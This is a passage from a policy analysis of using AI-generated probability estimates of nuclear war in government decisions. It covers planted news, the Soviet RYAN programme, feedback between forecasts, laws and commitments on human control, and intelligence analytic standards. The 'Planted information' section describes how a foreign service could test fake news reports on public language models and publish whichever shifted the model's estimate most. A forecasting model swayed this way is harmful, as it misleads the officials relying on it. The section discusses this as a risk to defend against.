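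Slovic and Lin conclude that institutions need guardrails that protect leaders from their worst impulses. Calibrating probability estimates would therefore not be enough, because even a perfectly calibrated 2% can contribute to a disaster if a briefing's layout makes it look small.

### Planted information

An adversary who knows that a government relies on a forecasting tool has a reason to manipulate it. Many of these tools search the news, so the easiest way to manipulate them is to publish news. A state that wants concessions could plant reports of warheads leaving storage, hoping that the estimate rises and the other government backs down. A state planning a surprise attack would instead publish many reports that suggest calm.

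Planting false stories is an old practice, but commercial language models let a foreign intelligence service test them first, which it could never do on a human analyst. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform uses models from the same families that anyone can use at home. The service could write several false reports, give each to a public version of the model with the analyst's question, and publish whichever one changed the answer most. The test wouldn't be perfect, because the military's version might have other instructions and documents.

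Real events can mislead a tool too. Before attacking Israel in October 1973, Egypt held repeated military exercises near the Suez Canal. Israeli intelligence had grown used to them and read the final preparations as one more exercise. In data from those months, no attack followed the earlier build-ups, so a statistical model trained on that data would have given a low probability of war just before Egypt attacked.

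Ambiguous signals can mislead a model even when nobody intends to deceive. After the American strikes on Iran in 2025, Iran retaliated against a US base in Qatar in a way that avoided casualties, and human analysts recognised this as restraint. Coded event data might record it only as a missile attack on an American base. A model that reads full news reports could detect the restraint, but only if the reporters had recognised it.

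### RYAN

In the 1980s, the Soviet Union tried to predict a nuclear attack systematically. Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, warned his officers in 1981 that the United States was preparing a nuclear first strike and launched an intelligence programme called RYAN, a Russian acronym for "nuclear missile attack". KGB officers abroad had to look for signs of preparation, such as lights on late at night in defence ministries or unusual blood drives.

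Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for British intelligence, later explained that many officers didn't believe an attack was coming but reported alarming signs because Moscow had asked for them. Moscow then took the reports as evidence that it had been right to worry. More people or faster computers wouldn't have fixed this, because the instructions to collectors already favoured one answer.

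The KGB also used a computer model, which the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board described in a secret 1990 review, declassified in 2015. According to the board, the model combined about 40,000 weighted pieces of military, political and economic data into a single measure of Soviet strength, with American strength set at 100. Soviet experts thought a score of 60 was enough for safety and a score below 40 would mean dangerous inferiority. By 1984 the score had fallen to about 45.

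That score had some of the same weaknesses as an AI-generated probability estimate, although it was not a probability. Nobody could check the 40,000 weights against past nuclear attacks by a superior power on a nuclear-armed state, because there had been none. A modest change in the weights might have moved the score from 45 to 39, below a threshold that Soviet officials took seriously, without any change in American behaviour.

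Historians disagree about how dangerous this was. The argument centres on Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983 that practised the release of nuclear weapons. It took place two months after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, and in the same year that President Reagan called the Soviet Union an evil empire. The advisory board thought that Soviet fears had probably been genuine and that the United States might have put relations on a hair trigger without realising it. Nate Jones, who has collected and published many of the documents, also takes the danger seriously. Simon Miles used records from the former Eastern bloc to reach the opposite conclusion in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020).

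Even if Miles is right about 1983, RYAN shows how a warning system can collect support for its own assumptions. If Jones is right, it also came close to contributing to a war. Most of what we know about the computer model comes from American intelligence, so the details deserve some caution.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

A weather forecast has no effect on the rain, but a forecast of nuclear war can affect the chance of war if leaders act on it. Suppose the evidence alone would lead each of two rivals to estimate a 1% chance that the other will attack. Each then takes precautions, and every percentage point in its own estimate adds k points to the other side's. If the two sides behave identically, their estimates settle at

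1% / (1 − k)

The estimates settle at 2% when k is 0.5 and at 10% when k is 0.9. When k is 1 or more, they keep rising until something else stops them. Real governments aren't this mechanical, but the formula shows why a small initial error can matter. If a tool wrongly raises both starting estimates from 1% to 2%, the final estimates also double, from 10% to 20% when k is 0.9.

The final estimate of 10% might even be accurate, because frightened governments with forces on alert are more likely to fight. Scoring the forecasts for accuracy would not reveal the problem, since they would match the danger they had helped create.

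Repeated exposure to AI-generated scenarios may also affect planners gradually. Human analysts have often been reluctant to predict unlikely disasters, because most such predictions turn out wrong and damage their reputations. An AI tool can easily generate hundreds of scenarios in which China responds to American naval movements with nuclear weapons. Planners who see that outcome every week may start to treat it as normal and build it into contingency plans, however improbable it was at the start. Whether this happens is an open question, and reading about disasters could equally make planners more careful.

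A forecast can also lead people to prevent the event it predicts. If the warnings of 2022 led Washington to mobilise Chinese and Indian pressure, and if that pressure helped to deter Moscow, then the 50% estimate was useful partly because it made nuclear use less likely. A score based on the outcome would still penalise the estimate because no nuclear weapon was used. The outcome would have been the same if the estimate had been exaggerated, so people could credit a tool that regularly overstates the danger with preventing nuclear use every time none occurs.

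### Leaders without numbers

A leader who refuses to look at any percentage still has to decide whether to disperse the bombers. In the example above, dispersal makes sense only if the risk is above 0.1%, so ordering it amounts to a bet that the risk is that high, even if she has never thought of it that way. Supporters of forecasting argue that it is better to state such beliefs openly so that others can question them.

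Without numbers, advisers can miss large disagreements about risk. Kennedy and Bundy later gave very different odds for the Cuban missile crisis, though Kennedy was describing war and Bundy a nuclear exchange. Two advisers with such different beliefs could agree that the situation was "very dangerous" and never notice that one thought the risk was thirty times as high as the other did. Unspoken estimates are also open to most of the same biases as written ones, including fear, wishful thinking and psychic numbing, and they are harder to correct afterwards because nobody wrote them down.

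Some scholars think AI's detached analysis could help leaders see a crisis from the other side's point of view and find room for restraint. During a recent India-Pakistan crisis, analytic tools reportedly helped clarify what was happening at Pakistani bases, which reduced the risk that someone would mistake routine movements for nuclear preparations. But those tools described activity at the bases and did not estimate the chance of nuclear war.

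The argument about unspoken numbers supports asking leaders and advisers to write down their own estimates and reasons. It gives much less support to adding an AI-generated figure, because the leader still has her private estimate after the tool produces one. If she writes down 0.5% and then sees the tool's 5%, she has reason to ask why they differ. If she sees the 5% first, her own estimate will probably move towards it before she writes it down.

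## Which laws and commitments limit AI in nuclear decisions?

According to Jensen and colleagues, all the nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea, seven of the nine, have promised in some form to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. People may read AI-generated probability estimates in a briefing before they make such a decision. The promises apply to those estimates only if they cover the analysis behind a launch decision as well as the decision itself.

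These laws and commitments also differ in legal force. An act of Congress binds American officials until Congress changes it. An executive policy binds them too, but the administration can replace it without a vote. A joint statement by two leaders or a resolution of the UN General Assembly creates political pressure but normally no legal duty.

### American policy

The broadest American promise is in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration's public statement of nuclear policy. The administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise beyond the launch decision, because the crews who watch for missiles and the people who write the crisis summary also inform the president.

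Even so, this use of the 3% estimate easily satisfies the promise, which requires a person to take part. The analyst types the question, reads the answer and copies it into the summary, and a watch officer reads the summary before passing it on. The promise doesn't require anyone involved to know whether 3% is right. Officials would come closer to breaking it if software posted a new estimate on the president's screen every hour with nobody checking, though they could still argue that a background figure isn't "critical".

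Having a person in the loop is also weaker protection than it sounds. Messmer (2025) points out in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003 despite having human operators. Those operators at least had a fact to check, whether the aircraft was hostile or friendly, while a person reviewing an AI's probability estimate for a nuclear scenario has no such fact to check it against.

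In October 2024 the Biden White House also issued a framework on AI in national security, which is more relevant to the analyst's situation. One of its prohibitions on agencies largely repeats the 2022 promise to keep a human in the loop. Another bars agencies from circulating intelligence analysis based solely on AI output unless they warn readers that it is.

Under that rule, a slide may say "AI assessment: 3% chance of nuclear use" but may not give the 3% without mentioning AI. The rule is easy to avoid, though. If the analyst read the articles herself and raised the tool's 2% to 3%, the figure would no longer rest solely on AI, and she could drop the label. Readers also can't tell from the label whether the estimate is ten times too high.

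It is unclear whether the Nuclear Posture Review or the 2024 framework still applies in late 2026. The Review was the policy of an administration that has left office. In January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI and told officials to review what agencies had done under it, which put the framework in doubt too. Jensen and colleagues still count the United States among the seven states in 2026, but that doesn't establish that the US commitment still includes the word "informing".

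Practice seems to be looser than either text. US officials told CNN that no single set of rules governs how AI-generated information is checked before operational use. According to Ynetnews's summary of their account, this came about because different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different tools, under inconsistent instructions and safety standards. The framework's warning rule wouldn't solve this problem even if it were in force, because an office can label a figure correctly without having checked it.

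### Acts of Congress

The US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 contains a statement of policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires "positive human actions". The statement is law and remains so whoever is president, but it creates no penalty and no test that a system must pass.

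It is also narrower than the 2022 promise. The safeguards it lists concern how weapons function and how crews confirm that an order is genuine and carry it out. These all apply around or after the president's decision. The 3% estimate comes before that decision, so the statement doesn't cover it.

In 2023, a group of senators and representatives introduced a stronger proposal, the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous AI Act. It would have denied federal money to any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. That Congress ended without passing it. Even this bill covered only launching weapons and choosing their targets, so it would not have stopped an analyst from asking a chatbot for probability estimates about Taiwan.

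President Trump signed the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026 on 18 December 2025. The Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* summarises its main nuclear provisions, which include a permanent minimum of 400 intercontinental missiles and a programme to develop new or modified nuclear weapons within five years. None of the provisions it describes concerns AI. This is only moderate evidence that the act has no nuclear provision on AI, because an overview of such a long law can miss a clause.

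Most of the act's many AI provisions are in the part on cyberspace, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The one most relevant to the analyst is elsewhere, in section 6602, which deals with the intelligence agencies. According to ARI's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, a summary by an American advocacy group, the section requires the agencies' chief information officer to identify widely used AI systems that several agencies could share, and provides for tracking how AI systems perform, including their limitations, the origin of their data and continued testing.

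This rule covers analysis, not launch decisions. If the analyst works for an intelligence agency and uses one of these systems, someone should be recording its weaknesses. An honest record would include that nobody has been able to test the system on nuclear use. But nothing in ARI's summary suggests that the record would have to appear next to the 3% estimate, or that the analyst would have to read it before asking her question.

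The act also creates a steering committee on the most advanced AI. According to the House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary*, the steering committee is to produce a policy framework for evaluating, adopting and governing such systems and for reducing their risks. It could decide that estimates of nuclear escalation need special treatment, but the Institute for Law & AI notes that it has no staff or budget of its own, need only meet once every three months, and must report to Congress by 31 January 2027. It may therefore meet only three or four times before the report is due.

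The act for fiscal year 2027 could add new provisions. For example, a draft from a subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee would set up regional hubs for testing and evaluating weapons and new technologies. The draft is not binding, and Congress often changes such provisions before the final vote.

### Britain and France

Britain and France describe their policy in almost the same words as the 2022 American review. In a 2022 paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, they and the United States committed to keeping human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution on AI in nuclear command systems, records this as Britain and France's long-standing policy.

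This is national policy, not a treaty obligation, but the General Assembly still cited it as current in December 2025. It is as broad as the American version and has the same weakness. A British official who put the 3% in a briefing for the prime minister would comply with the policy, because a human would be involved in informing the decision. Britain's 2022 defence AI strategy is more explicit. In it, the government promised to keep political control of its nuclear weapons in human hands "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", so it clearly expected that those systems might use AI.

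### Biden and Xi

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is the most important commitment for the Taiwan question because it is the only one the United States and China have made together. It is also one of the narrowest, since it does not mention "informing" the decision. As a political statement, it is not legally binding on either government.

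People often describe the statement as broader than it is. Messmer writes that the two presidents agreed to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions. But a president who reads an AI-generated estimate, believes it and orders a strike has kept human control over the decision in the ordinary sense of those words, even though AI influenced it. The statement would apply in the same way whether the estimate in her briefing was 3% or 40%.

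A broader promise between the two countries would be difficult to verify. Each could in principle show the other that a launch order goes through a person, but neither would be able or willing to show that no analyst in its government had asked a language model about the other's intentions.

### The General Assembly's resolution

On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution proposed by Mexico on AI in nuclear command. The Assembly demands "human control and oversight" of the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including those that contain AI. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that such systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. The resolution is a recommendation, despite the word "demands", and no state is legally bound to follow it.

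The demand covers whole systems, not only the launch decision. Whether it applies to the 3% estimate depends on where the software runs. If Strategic Command built a language model into the displays its officers use to monitor threats, the estimate would come from a nuclear command system and a human would have to oversee it. If the analyst got the same estimate from the same model on GenAI.mil, a general office platform, the demand would probably not apply, even if the estimate still reached the president.

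Of these texts, the resolution's preamble comes closest to addressing unreliable estimates. In it, the General Assembly expresses concern that AI could produce hallucinations and "flawed, inaccurate or misleading outputs", which could lead to accidental or unintended nuclear use. A greatly exaggerated probability would be a misleading output. But the preamble only gives reasons for the resolution and does not call for any action.

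The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to its record. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*. The United States and Russia had both opposed the resolution in committee the month before, when it passed by 115 to 8 (the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* also lists France, Israel and North Korea in its report of the committee vote, apparently as opponents.

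France thus apparently voted against a demand for something it says it already does. It probably doesn't object to AI rules in general, judging by the vote on a second resolution, about military AI as a whole. That resolution passed by 167 to 5 with 5 abstentions, and France, Britain and China are not among the ten states that the United Nations lists as opposing it or abstaining. RSIS suggests that the nuclear-armed states are wary of letting others regulate their use of nuclear weapons, which fits this pattern better. The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) similarly attributes the first resolution's limits to rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between states with and without nuclear weapons.

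### Since September 2026

Diplomats have often discussed AI in nuclear decisions in the past few months, but they have not produced a rule that binds a nuclear-armed state. On 19 October, the Indian delegate Manish Tewari told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans" (News India Times, *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges*, 2026). This covers only the launch decision. He added that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions", but he made no promise about the analysis that informs that decision.

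PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire* reports that, in the same committee, the United States argued that the UN is the wrong place to discuss "superintelligence" in the military domain. The European Union and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, insisted on human control. Supporters of international rules now look to a summit on responsible military AI in Nairobi next April. The 2025 resolution put AI in nuclear command back on the General Assembly's agenda for this session, but it is unclear whether the session has produced a new text.

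On 4 December the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control of their weapons. They warned about AI in early-warning systems as well as in command and control (WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*). Early warning helps inform decisions, so their warning goes further than the Biden–Xi statement. But all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, and none belongs to the treaty. Most belong to the older Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose review conference ended in May without agreement (Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026)).

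### No rule names the number

None of these texts mentions AI-generated probabilities of nuclear use. The table shows how each would apply to the 3%.

| Text | Status | Covers prior analysis? | Effect on a 3% in a briefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Executive policy, now uncertain | Yes | Allowed if a person handles it |
| US framework on AI, 2024 | Executive rules, now uncertain | Yes | Allowed, with a warning if it rests solely on AI |
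| US defence act, fiscal year 2025 | Law, but only a statement of policy | No | None |
| US defence act, fiscal year 2026, section 6602 | Law | Yes, in intelligence agencies | Allowed, with records kept on the tool |
| British and French policy | National policy | Yes | Allowed if a person is involved |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Political statement | No | None |
| UN resolution, 2025 | Recommendation | Partly | Needs human oversight if the tool is part of nuclear command |

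No publicly known rule prevents an official from presenting the 3% estimate to a president. Classified rules may be stricter. Strategic Command, for example, could have banned such estimates from its own briefings without disclosing the ban publicly.

The case that these texts discourage using AI-generated probability estimates in nuclear decisions rests on inference. The argument would be that governments promised human control because they wanted people to exercise judgement, and that a leader can't judge a figure that neither she nor her staff can check. On this view, a person who simply passes the figure along isn't exercising the control that governments promised.

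That is a reasonable account of why human control matters, but a weak interpretation of the texts. The governments that wrote them knew AI would help with analysis, and several of the texts provide for it. Leaders also rely on human judgements they can't check, including the CIA's 50% estimate for Ukraine, and nobody regards that as a loss of human control. Intelligence agencies' standards for their own written analysis give a better reason to keep the 3% out of a briefing, and they would apply equally to a figure a human had made up.

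### The case for more AI

Most of the pressure inside the Pentagon, including from the January 2026 strategy, is to use AI more and sooner, partly because officials fear that China will otherwise gain an advantage. The commanders of America's nuclear forces also want AI. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, said in 2024 that AI would improve decision-making in nuclear command but must never make the decisions, a position consistent with every commitment in the table.

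AI in early warning could also improve safety. Messmer argues that software can recognise patterns in sensor data faster and more thoroughly than people can, which could give leaders more time to decide and to calm a crisis. Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and crews need eight minutes to work out what they are seeing. If software cut that to three, the president would have 27 minutes instead of 22.

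Braulio Fausto, a disarmament diplomat from Mexico, which proposed the UN resolution, warned a forum in November that the speed of AI could shorten the time for decisions and leave less room for human deliberation (Karim, 2026, *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*). He also accepted that AI might improve security by identifying threats more accurately.

Both effects are possible. The five minutes saved by a faster warning can give the president more time to decide, but if commanders respond by expecting faster orders, she gains nothing. She could even be worse off if a crew would have used those minutes to discover that the apparent missiles were a sensor fault. The outcome depends on procedures, so a government that wants the benefit would need a rule that reserves the saved time for deliberation, which none of the commitments above contains.

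The argument for early warning doesn't extend to the 3% estimate, because engineers can't test it the way they test missile-warning software. Messmer herself warns that a system trained on other kinds of crisis would be more likely to miss or misread the signals in a nuclear one. She also distinguishes rules-based software, which always gives the same answer to the same input, from neural networks (which include language models), whose answers people may be unable to explain or reproduce.

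AI could still give people more time before a crisis by detecting things they have overlooked. If a tool flagged that three Chinese missile brigades had left their bases in the same week, an analyst could check the satellite images, and diplomats might have days to ask Beijing about it. To check, the analyst needs the list of brigades and the dates, which the tool can supply without estimating the probability of nuclear use.

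## What standards must an estimate meet before planners rely on it?

American intelligence analysts already have written standards for telling policymakers how likely something is. The main document is Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies. The directive doesn't mention AI, but it covers the agencies' finished analysis whether a person or a tool produced the number. By itself, it doesn't bind a military planner outside those agencies who uses the same number.

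Directive 203 sets nine standards for analysis. Analysts must describe their sources and methods, explain their uncertainty, separate information from assumptions and judgements, and consider alternatives. They must also make the analysis relevant and logical, explain any change from earlier judgements, be as accurate as the evidence allows, and use visuals where they help.

The standard on uncertainty distinguishes likelihood, which is how probable an event is, from analytic confidence, which is how good the basis for that judgement is. People often confuse the two, so analysts are not allowed to state both in the same sentence. For example, a reader could take "We have low confidence that nuclear use is unlikely" to mean either that the evidence is thin or that nuclear use is fairly likely.

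### The bottom of the scale

American analysts must use one of two sets of standard terms to express likelihood. Britain has a similar scale, the Probability Yardstick, set out in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) by the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), whose office sets standards for British analysts.

| American terms | Range | British term | Range |
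|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0% to about 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | About 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | About 55–75% |
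| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | About 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | About 95% to just under 100% |

These scales work well for most intelligence questions, but they are too coarse for nuclear use. On the British scale, 1% and 0.01% are both "a remote chance". The American scale starts at 1%, so it has no term for 0.01%, and an analyst would presumably call both "almost no chance". Yet a 5% chance every 30 days compounds to about 46% over a year, and a 0.01% chance to about 0.1%. In the earlier example, dispersing the bombers made sense only if the risk was above 0.1%, and a commander who reads "a remote chance" can't tell whether it is.

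PHIA explains that analysts use words rather than numbers so that readers don't see too much precision in their judgements, most of which are not based on quantitative data. That is a good reason not to print "3%", but replacing it with "a remote chance" removes the false precision without otherwise improving the estimate. Officials could split the lowest probability band into powers of ten, but nobody could show which of these narrower bands the Taiwan standoff belongs in.

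British officials do make finer distinctions elsewhere. According to a document released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), they may leave a risk out of the national risk assessment if its reasonable worst case has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring over the next one to two years. The document converts this to 0.00001%, but the correct figure is 0.001%. Both are "a remote chance" on the yardstick, so someone using only the standard wording would not see the hundredfold error.

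### Rules on AI in intelligence work

Under a newer American directive, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (Directive 505, 2025), staff remain accountable for any analysis they derive from AI, and they must be able to challenge and reject its findings. Agencies must tell recipients when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless security or operational reasons prevent it. They must also keep testing their AI for unexpected changes in performance and, where relevant, design and deploy it so that staff can follow Directive 203.

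Most of the directive doesn't apply to free public tools that an agency hasn't modified, which is a large gap. If the analyst works for an intelligence agency and asks her Taiwan question on GenAI.mil, the directive probably applies, because she is using the tool for intelligence. If she asked a free chatbot instead, Directive 203 would still cover the report she wrote afterwards.

These rules may change. Directive 505 takes its minimum risk practices from the Biden administration's 2024 framework, whose status is now uncertain. The Federation of American Scientists' list of published texts, *Intelligence Community Directives*, shows no replacement for either directive. The Director of National Intelligence must by law keep the agencies' AI policies up to date, according to PolicyRisk's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies*.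 Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026) reported in March that the director's office was drafting a new framework and standards, mainly to speed up adoption.

An American standard issued in December 2024 covers how intelligence officers should cite generative AI (Federal News Network). A citation shows where an estimate such as 3% came from, but it doesn't help the reader judge whether the estimate is right.

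Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ commissioned CETaS's *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), a report on how to communicate AI-enriched intelligence to senior decision-makers without weakening analytical rigour. Britain's general standards, published the following year (PHIA, 2025), don't mention AI, but they would still apply to the analyst's 3%. They require judgements to be falsifiable, with a hypothesis, a likelihood in words and a timeframe, and they require analysts to keep a fully referenced version for audit.

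Analysts may follow the rules without doing the thinking the rules are meant to ensure. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, warns that writing with AI may push analysts towards the most common interpretation, although analytic standards encourage dissent. An analyst could ask a tool for three alternative explanations, get three versions of the conventional view, and still technically comply with Directive 203.

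Outside intelligence, the best-known American guidance is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. It is voluntary and has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. For the Taiwan question, an office would put someone in charge of the tool, define what the estimate is for, test it, and then decide whether to use it. The office would not be able to complete the test. Under the framework, organisations should document risks they can't measure, so the office would record that nobody knows how far off the 3% might be.

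### Approval for one purpose

The Pentagon's rules for models and simulations are more demanding. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024), anyone who uses a model to support the department's decisions needs three things:

- Verification: the model matches its developer's description and specifications.
- Validation: someone has determined how accurately the model represents the real world for its intended use.
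- Accreditation: an official has certified the model as acceptable for that specific purpose.

The rules don't mention AI. They define a model as a physical, mathematical or otherwise logical representation of a system or process. That definition clearly covers a simulated crisis like Payne's if the Pentagon used one to support a decision, but whether it covers a chatbot that returns a percentage is open to interpretation. The reasons for the rules apply to both, since a commander may act on the output of either.

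Officials accredit a model for a specific purpose, so good performance at another task isn't enough. The simulated expert panels estimated hacking success rates well, but planners would need separate evidence before relying on them for nuclear scenarios. The table applies this test to four possible uses of a language model.

| Intended use | What validation would compare | Is the evidence available? |
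|---|---|---|
| Estimating the chance of nuclear use, to help set alert levels | Estimates with the outcomes of hundreds of comparable crises | No |
| Estimating the chance of a clash at sea within 30 days | Forecasts with recorded incidents | Yes, after some months |
| Listing routes from a clash to nuclear use, for experts to discuss | The tool's list with experts' lists and known near misses | Partly |
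| Finding contradictions in a set of human estimates | The tool's findings with a calculation by hand | Yes |

More money or a better model wouldn't supply the missing crises for the first use.

The Pentagon's rules set no minimum score, and they let officials tailor the process to the importance and risk of the decision. An official could accredit the tool on weak evidence, but would at least have to sign the accreditation and record the model's version, data and known limitations. The version matters because the Pentagon plans to replace its models quickly.

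### The 3%, line by line

In the earlier example, the analyst's careful note became one line in a summary: "AI assessment: 3% chance of nuclear use". The table compares that line with the standards above. We infer that the Pentagon's validation rule applies to it.

| Requirement | What is missing | Would better documentation fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Describe sources and methods (Directive 203) | The model, its version, the prompt and the articles | Mostly, but nobody can say which training texts shaped the number |
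| Use a standard likelihood term (Directive 203) | "Almost no chance" or "remote" | Yes, although the term covers everything from 1% to 5% |
| State confidence and its basis (Directive 203) | Any statement of confidence | Yes, but "low confidence" doesn't make the number better |
| Separate information from judgement (Directive 203) | Which parts are reported facts and which the model inferred | Partly, since the model's stated reasons may not have produced the number |
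| Consider alternatives (Directive 203) | Other ways the crisis could develop | Yes |
| Explain changes (Directive 203) | A note that last week's 1% came from another model | Yes, if she also runs both models on the same news |
| Give a hypothesis and timeframe (PHIA) | A definition of nuclear use and the 30-day limit | Yes |
| Tell recipients that AI was involved (Directive 505) | Nothing | Not needed |
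| Be as accurate as possible (Directive 203) | Evidence that 3% is about right | No |
| Validate for the intended use (Department of Defense) | A comparison with real outcomes | No |

An analyst who fixed every problem she could might write: "There is almost no chance that any country will detonate a nuclear weapon in the Taiwan crisis in the next 30 days. We have low confidence in this judgement because there are too few comparable crises to check it against. Five runs of the AI tool gave figures from 0.5% to 5%." She states likelihood and confidence in separate sentences, as Directive 203 requires, and gives the range across runs to show that the number is unstable.

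The documented version is much better than the original line, but a commander still couldn't use it to decide whether to disperse the bombers. There is also a risk that some readers will trust it more than they trusted the bare 3%, because a version number, a source list and a confidence statement make it look like the product of a tested method.

The analyst can't leave nuclear risk out of her report, because Directive 203 bars analysts from avoiding difficult judgements to reduce the risk of being wrong. The directive doesn't require her to take those judgements from a tool, and if she makes them herself, the commander can at least question her about them.

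### Uses that don't depend on the exact figure

The Carnegie Endowment researchers devised a measure that can be useful even when experts disagree about the size of the risk. They call it the return on risk reduction investment, or R3I. For each step on the escalation ladder, they calculated how much the chance of all-out war would fall if the chance of that step fell by 1%:

R3I = percentage fall in the chance of all-out war ÷ percentage fall in the chance of the step

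A step's R3I is the share of the total risk of all-out war that passes through it. If every route to war passes through the step, cutting the chance of that step by 1% cuts the chance of war by 1%, so its R3I is 1. If only a tenth of the risk passes through it, its R3I is 0.1. People who disagree about the size of the total risk can still agree on a step's R3I.

In the earlier example, one expert gave every step on the ladder a 10% chance and the other gave every step a 1% chance. The table shows their R3Is, first without shortcuts and then with a one-in-a-million chance that the opening crisis leads directly to a nuclear attack on a US state.

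| | Expert who gives 10% per step | Expert who gives 1% per step |
|---|---|---|
| All-out war, no shortcut | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 billion |
| R3I of each step | 1 | 1 |
| All-out war, with shortcut | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| R3I of each step | 0.91 | 0.0001 |
| R3I of the shortcut | 0.09 | 0.9999 |

The experts' totals are far apart without the shortcut, but they agree completely about the value of preventing each step. When the shortcut is included, their totals are much closer, but they disagree about what to prevent. R3I removes disagreement about the size of the risk but not about the route.

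The workshop rankings agreed fairly well. The highest returns came from three steps: from an adversary's nuclear alert to its first nuclear use, from that use to American nuclear use, and from American nuclear use to an attack on a US state. A few participants ranked the shortcuts first.

Less predictably, the participants' estimates implied a 40% to 45% chance that fewer than 100 people would have died by the time an adversary put its nuclear forces on alert. Preventing early alerts may therefore be a neglected way to reduce the risk. Early alerts are also a more practical target than the highest levels of escalation, because there have been real alerts to study.

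R3I ranks steps but doesn't show how to prevent them or what prevention would cost. When the researchers told participants which step had the highest return by their own numbers, many struggled to name a practical way to make it less likely. Participants would probably have suggested most of their measures, such as hotlines and changes to declared nuclear policy, without the exercise. The researchers were disappointed that it did so little to advance the debate about prevention.

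A language model could help with this kind of comparison. The analyst could ask several models for the chance of each step under two policies, such as with and without a working hotline to Beijing, and repeat the question many times. If the hotline lowers the estimate for the same step in nearly every run, she has a hypothesis to take to experts. If the policy with the lower estimate changes from run to run, she should drop the comparison. An error that inflates both estimates equally would cancel out, but even a stable result could be wrong, because the models may have learned it from the same few strategists.

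Other uses don't require an accurate probability. A model can list routes to nuclear use that a planning group has overlooked, and the group can judge each one. It can sort experts' written reasons by the route they fear most, and an analyst can check the sorting against the texts. It can also find contradictions between experts' numbers and their words. An expert who gives 50% to each of the three steps up to nuclear use implies a chance of 12.5%, so if her summary calls nuclear use "remote", she needs to change one or the other. The Carnegie Endowment researchers consider exposing such mismatches one of the main benefits of forecasting. They also suggest asking both teams in a war game to estimate the chance of nuclear use as play goes on, to see where their fears differ.

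### Carnegie's advice

The Carnegie Endowment researchers urge forecasters not to give probabilities of nuclear use to two or three significant figures. They think even rounding to the nearest power of ten is not enough. Forecasters should state the uncertainty prominently and, where possible, put numbers on it.

One recommendation is that decision-makers demand a statement of uncertainty with every numerical forecast from an intelligence agency. The simplest version is the range of individual estimates behind the agreed figure. A leader who makes her own estimate can ask herself what is most likely to make it wrong. She should also ask her advisers, separately if possible, which route to nuclear war they think is most likely. Two advisers who both say 3% may be thinking of completely different wars, in which case their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

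This advice is hard to apply to an AI tool. The range from fourteen runs of one model mostly reflects random variation, rather than the differences in reading and experience that separate fourteen experts. If a leader asks the tool for the most likely route, the answer may be unrelated to its 3% estimate.

### A worked restriction

A headquarters could apply all this by adopting a short rule that nobody may put an AI-generated probability of nuclear use into a product that supports decisions about alert levels, targeting or crisis response. The rule would have to cover words such as "remote" when they stand for the tool's figure, and rankings of military options that depend on a hidden estimate of escalation. It would not cover a report that three missile brigades have left their bases, because people can check that.

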